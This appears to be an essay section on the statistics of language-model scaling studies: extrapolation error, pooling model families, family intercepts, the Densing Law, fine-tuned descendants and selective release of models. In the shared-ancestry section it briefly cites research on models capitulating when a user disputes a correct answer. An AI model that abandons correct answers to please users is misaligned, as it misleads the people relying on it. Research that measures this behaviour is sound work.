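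A curve that fits smaller runs better may not predict larger ones better. Krajewski and colleagues also tried a more flexible curve with a bend in it, which fitted the smaller runs better than their simple formula (average R² of 0.993 against 0.986) but was slightly worse on average at predicting the larger ones. The simple formula had the smaller error on TriviaQA (2.6 points against 4.2), while the flexible curve had the smaller error on WebQuestions, another factual test (0.3 points against 1.7).

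Loss curves have a similar weakness. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted loss as a power law in compute and got an exponent of 0.048 or 0.074, depending on the lowest loss it assumed a model could reach.

Even when a straight line is the right shape, the error grows outside the range of the data. For K sizes with independent errors of σ points each, the standard error of the line at x = log N is

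σ × √(1/K + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²)

where xⱼ is the logarithm of each size and x̄ is their average. With five evenly spaced sizes from 0.1 to 10 billion parameters and σ of 1.6, the error is 1.2 points at 10 billion, 2.1 at 100 billion and 3.1 at 1,000 billion. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts of loss and adds that a change in the data or the optimizer can alter the curve itself, which no such formula covers.

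Errors at the ends of the size range change a forecast most, as *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows for power laws. In the five-size example, a 1-point error in the middle model moves the forecast at 1,000 billion parameters by 0.2 points, while the same error in the largest model moves it by 1.4. The results at the ends are also often the least reliable, because poor training settings tend to hurt the smallest models most and the largest model is the most expensive to train twice.

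When a study tests only a few model sizes, a straight line is a reasonable summary of the scores within that range, provided that none is close to the floor or ceiling. If some scores are, a sigmoid with its floor fixed at the guessing rate is better, and the researcher should try several ceilings. In either case, plotting the individual scores lets readers judge the shape.

Forecasters should hold back the largest model and predict its score from the others. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026), a study of models that reason in images, did this with five seeds per size. It fitted curves to the error rates of models from 7.6 million to 130 million parameters and used them to predict those of a 458-million-parameter model. One of its two predictions was within 2% of the measured value and the other within 8%. This supports extrapolating the curves to 3.5 times the largest fitted size, but most claims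 about future models require extrapolating much further.

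## Pooling models from different families

A study that fits one line to models from many developers covers a wider range of sizes than any single family does. But the line reflects both differences between model sizes within a family and differences between families whose models happen to differ in size. The table gives the accuracy of four models from two invented families.

| Family | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
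|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 40% | 60% |
| B | 35% | 55% | |

Within each family, scores rise 20 points per tenfold increase in parameters, but a single line fitted to all four models rises only 12.5. The line is flatter because the largest model comes from the weaker family and the smallest from the stronger one. Its R² is 0.74, so the problem isn't apparent from the fit.

The omitted-variable formula gives the same result. Family A models score 15 points lower than other models of the same size, and family A's share of the models rises by 50 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters. Leaving family out of the regression therefore lowers the slope by 15 × 0.5, or 7.5 points. If family A were 15 points ahead instead, the pooled slope would be 27.5.

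### Family intercepts and clustered errors

The usual repair is to give each family its own starting level, called an intercept, and fit one slope for all of them:

accuracy = a_family + b × log N

This amounts to subtracting each family's average accuracy and average log size from its models' values before fitting the line. In the example, every model is 10 points and half an order of magnitude above or below its family's average, so the slope is 20 points per order of magnitude.

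The shared slope is a weighted average of the families' own slopes, and families that span a wider range of sizes get more weight. A family with two models of 1 and 100 billion parameters gets 55 times the weight of a family with two models of 7 and 13 billion. A family with only one model has no influence on the slope, because its intercept can fit that model exactly.

An intercept removes only what is constant within a family, such as a tokenizer or a data filter that every size shares. If both developers trained their larger model on five times as many tokens, and a tenfold increase in tokens adds 8 points, then 5.6 of the 20 points come from the extra text, and the slope still includes them. The slope would also include the effects of cleaner data at larger sizes or distillation at smaller ones.

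Adding the log of the number of training tokens (log D) to the regression can separate the effect of tokens from that of model size, but only if families train models of similar size on different numbers of tokens. Released families do, but the estimate then relies on the assumption that extra tokens improve performance equally in every family.

Models from one family also tend to miss a fitted line in the same direction, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If each family has m models, the true variance of the pooled slope exceeds the usual estimate by a factor of about

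1 + (m − 1) × r_x × r_e

where r_x is the correlation between the log sizes of two models in the same family, and r_e is the correlation between their errors. With six models per family, an r_e of 0.5 and an r_x of 0.2, the factor is 1.5, and the true standard error is 22% larger than reported. Researchers can allow for this by using clustered standard errors or by resampling whole families instead of single models. Neither method is reliable with only a handful of families.

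### Scholarly references from 16 models

The regression by Smith and colleagues covers recall without answer options and includes both model size and a measure of fact frequency. The main analysis uses 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The 24 topics come from six fields, each with four topics that range from broad to narrow. The scoring has four steps:

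1. The model lists ten scholarly references on a topic, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. A program called SourceVerify looks for each reference in catalogues such as OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and compares the title, identifier, authors, year and venue.
3. Each field earns 1 point for a match, part of a point for a partial match, nothing if the program can't confirm it, and −1 if the catalogues contradict it. A weighted average of the fields gives an authenticity score, with negative averages set to zero.
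4. Another language model, Kimi K2, rates the reference's relevance as 1, 0.5 or 0. Quality is authenticity multiplied by relevance.

The automatic check seems sound. It agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of 301 ratings, and in all 17 disagreements it had failed to confirm a real paper. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, so the reported agreement excludes that researcher's ratings.

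Smith and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the 384 combinations of model and topic:

quality = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = 1.48 × log P + 0.46 × log S − 5.19

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of OpenAlex works on the topic, a proxy for how often the training text covers that topic. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula predicts a quality of 0.12 for a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.35 for one with 70 billion and 0.62 for one with 405 billion.

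The idea behind the formula is that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap and interfere with one another. A larger model has less interference, and a frequent concept has a stronger signal. Smith and colleagues say this account motivates the sigmoid but doesn't prove it.

With the families pooled, size alone explains 42% of the variance, and adding topic frequency raises R² to 0.60. The paper reports a higher R² within families, 0.74 to 0.94, but most of the apparent improvement comes from averaging rather than from separating the families. The within-family figures match those obtained by plotting each model's published average against size alone, and averaging over 24 topics removes a lot of noise. Model averages pooled across families give an R² of 0.79.

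The 384 observations are not independent either, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Each model contributes 24 of them, all with the same parameter count. If errors on two topics correlate at 0.2 within a model, the standard error of the size coefficient should be about 2.4 times the reported 0.09. The coefficient of 1.48 would then be about seven standard errors from zero, which still supports the finding that larger models recall better.

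The frequency coefficient is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it implies that a model with ten times the parameters does equally well on topics with about 1,650 times fewer works. In Gu and colleagues' controlled experiments, the same increase in size let models learn facts only about 14 times rarer. As Smith and colleagues also note, the number of works on a topic is a poor measure of how often any one reference appears in text, because more works means more distinct papers as well as more mentions of the famous ones.

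Models also choose which references to give, so on a broad topic they need to recall only ten famous works. Larger models choose more obscure works. The median correct reference from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B model. The larger model is in effect tested on harder items, which probably makes the measured slope too shallow.

The regression also doesn't control for token counts, and every model got the same prompt. Smith and colleagues list the single prompt among their limitations, along with testing only one kind of fact, relying on English, not knowing the training data and having few model sizes per family. They add that an observational design can't establish that training frequency causes better recall.

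The paper's most ambitious forecast is that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach a quality of 0.90 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. The published coefficients give 33 trillion. Both figures are at least 20 times the parameter count of the largest model tested.

### Do families differ only in level?

If Smith and colleagues are right that training and data curation change a family's level but not its slope, the right statistical model has one shared slope and a separate intercept for each family. The Llama family is well ahead in their published averages. Under the shared slope, a Qwen model would need almost six times as many parameters as a Llama model to match it. The shared slope is 0.23 per tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 0.26 for a single line fitted to all 16 models, but the Llama models account for 81% of the weight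 in the shared-slope estimate.

The similar slope estimates are weaker evidence for equal slopes than they appear. The table recalculates these estimates from the published averages after one change to each family.

| Family | Models | Published slope | Change | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6 | 0.22 | Only the three original Llama 3.1 models | 0.19 |
| Gemma | 4 | 0.24 | Only the three Gemma 3 models | 0.16 |
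| Qwen3 | 3 | 0.37 | Thinking mode on | 0.17 |

Gemma's slope depends on a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, at the top of the range. The three Mistral models come from three different releases, so no similar check is possible. Llama's six entries include Hermes, a fine-tuned copy of the 405-billion-parameter model, but dropping it lowers the slope only from 0.224 to 0.219.

Smith and colleagues attribute the steepness of Qwen's line to its smallest model. The thinking-mode result supports this explanation, since the slope falls by more than half when the same weights are used but the models reason first. In any case, Qwen's published slope exceeds Llama's by 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.16. Three models over a fourfold range of sizes are too few to determine whether Qwen differs from the other families.

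Larger tests show bigger differences. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams, and translated them into English. For each family, the table gives the gain per tenfold increase in parameters between the smallest and largest models they tested.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Original language | English |
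|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 8, 70 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 | 8, 32 | 7 | 4 |
| Aya Expanse | 8, 32 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 27 | 18 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 21 | 13 |

The Apertus family gains almost nothing from nearly nine times the parameters, while Llama gains 20 points in the original languages. Some of these differences may come from the test format, which required models to reply with a letter, and from how well the small models handle each language. Even so, an average slope across these families would describe few of them well.

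Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, also found large differences. They gathered the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and combined them into a few underlying measures of capability. The first of these, a weighted average of all the scores, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within each family it rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, but at very different rates:

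| Family | Gain per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| OPT | 0.13 |
| Pythia | 0.17 |
| Falcon | 0.29 |
| Llama | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 | 0.52 |
| CodeLlama | 0.58 |

These are slopes on compute. The slope on parameter count is the slope on compute times 1 + δ, where δ is the slope of log tokens on log parameter count within the family. For Pythia, δ is zero, so the slope stays at 0.17. For a family with constant tokens per parameter, δ is one, so the slope doubles.

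The combined measure also reflects knowledge poorly, because it gives the most weight to a set of school mathematics problems and the second most to MMLU. Pythia scores near chance on MMLU when it answers by letter, and Llama 2 covers the sizes at which models get better at answering that way. The fourfold spread in slopes could therefore be partly due to the skills needed for the benchmarks rather than how much each family learns.

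Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, measured how well a single slope describes a leaderboard of more than 4,000 models. They let the slope vary with the benchmark, the model's architecture, who submitted it and how it was tuned, and then calculated

reliability = b² / (b² + total variance of the slopes)

where b is the average slope. For raw scores, the reliability was 0.53, which means that slopes typically differ from the average by 94% of its value. Some of that variation comes from differences between benchmarks and not between families. For a general factor estimated from the answers to individual questions, the reliability was 0.97, so slopes typically differ by only 18%. A general capability may thus have a stable relation with size even where a particular test doesn't. A claim about factual knowledge concerns a particular kind of test, so it can't borrow the higher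 figure.

### Predicting scores across families

A family-specific slope is hard to estimate because most families have only three to five sizes. Ruan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that families convert compute into capability at different rates, but that a given level of capability leads to the same performance on harder tasks in every family. They can then predict performance on those tasks from standard benchmark scores, even for models such as GPT-4 whose size is secret. They can also express a model's capability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. But their method predicts scores from other scores, so it doesn't show how much of a model's capability comes from its size.

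Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, bring size back in. They assume that a few skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, underlie the benchmark scores and that each skill follows

skill = a_family + b₁ × log N + b₂ × log D + b₃ × log N × log D

The slopes are the same for every family, so testing one model is enough to estimate a new family's intercept and predict how its larger models will perform. The last term lets the effect of extra parameters depend on the number of training tokens. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the intercept as a family's efficiency at turning compute into skill, and note that it absorbs hidden factors such as data quality and post-training. They treat the base and post-trained versions of a family as separate families, so post-training can change the intercept.

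On 12 benchmarks and up to 30 families, the Sloth formula predicted held-out models about as well as, or better than, a version without the shared skills. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that a much simpler formula, with training compute and a family intercept, did slightly better than the paper's own method, which was about as accurate as Sloth. Family intercepts are therefore useful for prediction, but a formula can predict well without its slope isolating the effect of parameters. A compute formula, for example, assumes that a tenfold increase in parameters has the same effect as a tenfold increase in tokens.

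Liu and colleagues analyzed 92 models to study what explains the intercepts. For MMLU with five worked examples, the table gives the average error in predicting a model's score from different sets of information.

| Information used | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Median score of the other models | 12.3 |
| Size and tokens, log-linear formula | 8.4 |
| Size and tokens, decision trees | 4.0 |
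| Size, tokens, data and design, decision trees | 3.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from using a more flexible method on the same two numbers, model size and token count. Details of data and design add only half a point, but they may matter more than that, because decision trees can also use a token count as a family label. All the Pythia models, for instance, were trained on 300 billion tokens, so a tree fitted to the scores of some of them can use that count to predict the scores of the others. Unless researchers keep whole families out of the trees' training set, part of the apparent effect of size and tokens may be the effect of the family's data.

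Because some developers don't disclose their training mixtures, Liu and colleagues estimated them by having each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts with no prompt and sorting the results into categories such as web pages, books and code. Where the real mixture was public, the estimated share of web text correlated with the true share at 0.92. Researchers could use such estimates to check whether the mixture changes with size within a model family, although the method can't count how often a given fact appears in the training data.

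### The Densing Law

If newer models do better at the same size, pooling models of different ages confounds size with progress. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, propose a measure of that progress called capability density, calculated as follows:

1. Train small reference models with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, and fit their loss on benchmark answers to N and D.
2. Fit a sigmoid that converts this loss into a benchmark score, using larger models as well.
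3. For a released model, find the number of parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to get the same score. This is its effective size.
4. Divide the effective size by the actual size.

Among 29 open base models, the highest density so far doubled about every 3.3 months. Tsinghua University, in *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, updates this figure to 3.5 months for February 2023 to April 2025. By this law, after 3.5 months a developer could match the best current model with half the parameters.

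Training on more text raises a model's density under this definition, because every model is compared with a reference trained on 1 trillion tokens. Under the re-estimated Chinchilla formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion, so longer training alone gives it a density of 2.9. The first Llama models had densities below 0.1 and later ones reached about 3, so longer training explains only part of the rise. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise to more and better data.

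The tests are also weak evidence about factual recall. Four of the five benchmarks cover reasoning, mathematics or programming, and the fifth is MMLU. Xiao and colleagues warn that contamination and the use of instruction data in pretraining could inflate the scores. Newer models' lead on MMLU largely vanished when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned old and new models on the same task-relevant data. On obscure facts, Li found a gain of only about a tenth of the 1.3 points a month that the Densing Law would predict.

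Limited storage gives reason to doubt that knowledge could follow the law for long. A doubling every 3.5 months multiplies density by about 170 over the 26 months that the updated figure covers. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits of fact per parameter, and even if every bit of a 16-bit weight held facts, that would be only eight times as much. Released models may start well below their capacity, which leaves more room for improvement, but the gains can't stay exponential.

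The law also tracks the best model to date, and that record tends to rise as developers release more models, even if the typical model doesn't improve. A pooled study of size and knowledge should therefore include release date as a variable, but it shouldn't correct for progress by assuming a doubling every few months. Family intercepts account for most of the effect of release date when all of a family's sizes come out together, but not when a family mixes generations, as Smith and colleagues' Gemma models do.

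### Shared ancestry

Many released models are fine-tuned copies of other models, and counting each as a new observation makes a result look more certain than it is. Suppose ten developers fine-tune the 100-billion-parameter model of family A from the example, and every copy scores 60%. The pooled slope stays at 12.5, but its standard error falls from 5.3 to 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval shrinks to roughly 9.5 to 15.5 and excludes the true slope of 20, although the copies add no information about the effect of size.

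Hardy and colleagues note that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or quantized versions of a few base models, and they call counting these as independent observations pseudo-replication. Merged models are an especially difficult case because they average the weights of several parents and so don't belong to a single family. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) maps the descendants of Qwen-2.5-7B alone and finds a network of merged models, some made through several merges.

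A model can also be derived from another of a different size. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested how eight models respond when a user disputes a correct answer. They counted the five Qwen sizes separately but treated their Llama evidence as resting on the 8-billion-parameter model alone, because the two smaller Llama models derive from it. A study of knowledge should likewise avoid counting derived models as separate evidence.

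A small model pruned or distilled from a larger one isn't always unusually good for its size. Xiao and colleagues compared several such models with the larger models they came from, and only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than its parent. They suggest that developers trained the others too little after compression. But the bias in the slope depends on how the small models would have scored with ordinary training at the same size, which this comparison can't show.

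Where developers don't disclose ancestry, researchers can look for it in the models themselves. *TokenPrint* (2026) computes a similarity score between models and reports these averages:

| Relation between two models | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Trained on identical data | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned version and its base | 0.33 |
| Same lineage | 0.28 |
| Successive generations | 0.25 |
| Unrelated | 0.17 |

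Models trained on identical data were as similar to each other as a base model is to its fine-tuned version, so separate training doesn't make two models independent. Successive generations of the same model family were also more alike than unrelated models, so an analysis that treats Llama 2 and Llama 3 as separate clusters may still overstate its precision. The method isn't exact enough to reconstruct a family tree. Among five models distilled from DeepSeek R1, the true base was the closest match for only one, though it was among the two closest for all five.

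### Selective release

Researchers can pool only the models that developers choose to publish. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on a public comparison platform and published the best, according to work cited by Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*. If several variants are equally good, the one with the highest score has usually been lucky. For k variants, the expected inflation is

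σ × √(1 − ρ) × m_k

where σ is the standard error of each score, ρ is the correlation between the variants' errors, and m_k is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 2.0 for 27 variants. On a 1,000-question test with a standard error of 1.6 points, the best of 27 independent variants would score about 3.2 points too high. With a correlation of 0.9, the inflation falls to 1 point.

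The correct correlation depends on how the researcher combines the scores. Yang and Chen tested five fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model on MMLU and a smaller set of mathematics problems. The typical correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but 0.46 when they averaged the two test scores, because the smaller test contributed 91% of the sampling variance. When they resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. Similar answers on most questions therefore don't guarantee that choosing the best variant is harmless.

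This inflation biases the slope only if it varies with size. Small models cost less to train, so a developer can try more versions of them, which would raise their published scores and flatten the slope. Withholding disappointing large models steepens it. Suppose that a tenfold increase in parameters adds 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between projects. If developers release the larger model only when it gains at least 10 points, the average gain among released pairs is 14. A family intercept can't remove this bias, because it arises within families.

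Liu and colleagues tested for a related problem, the tendency of noisy results to look large and attract attention. After a standard correction, common architectural choices were associated with gains of only about 1.5 to 3.4 points. But the correction covers only public models. Liu and colleagues note that it can't account for designs that nobody trained or reported. It also can't account for failed large models that companies never released.
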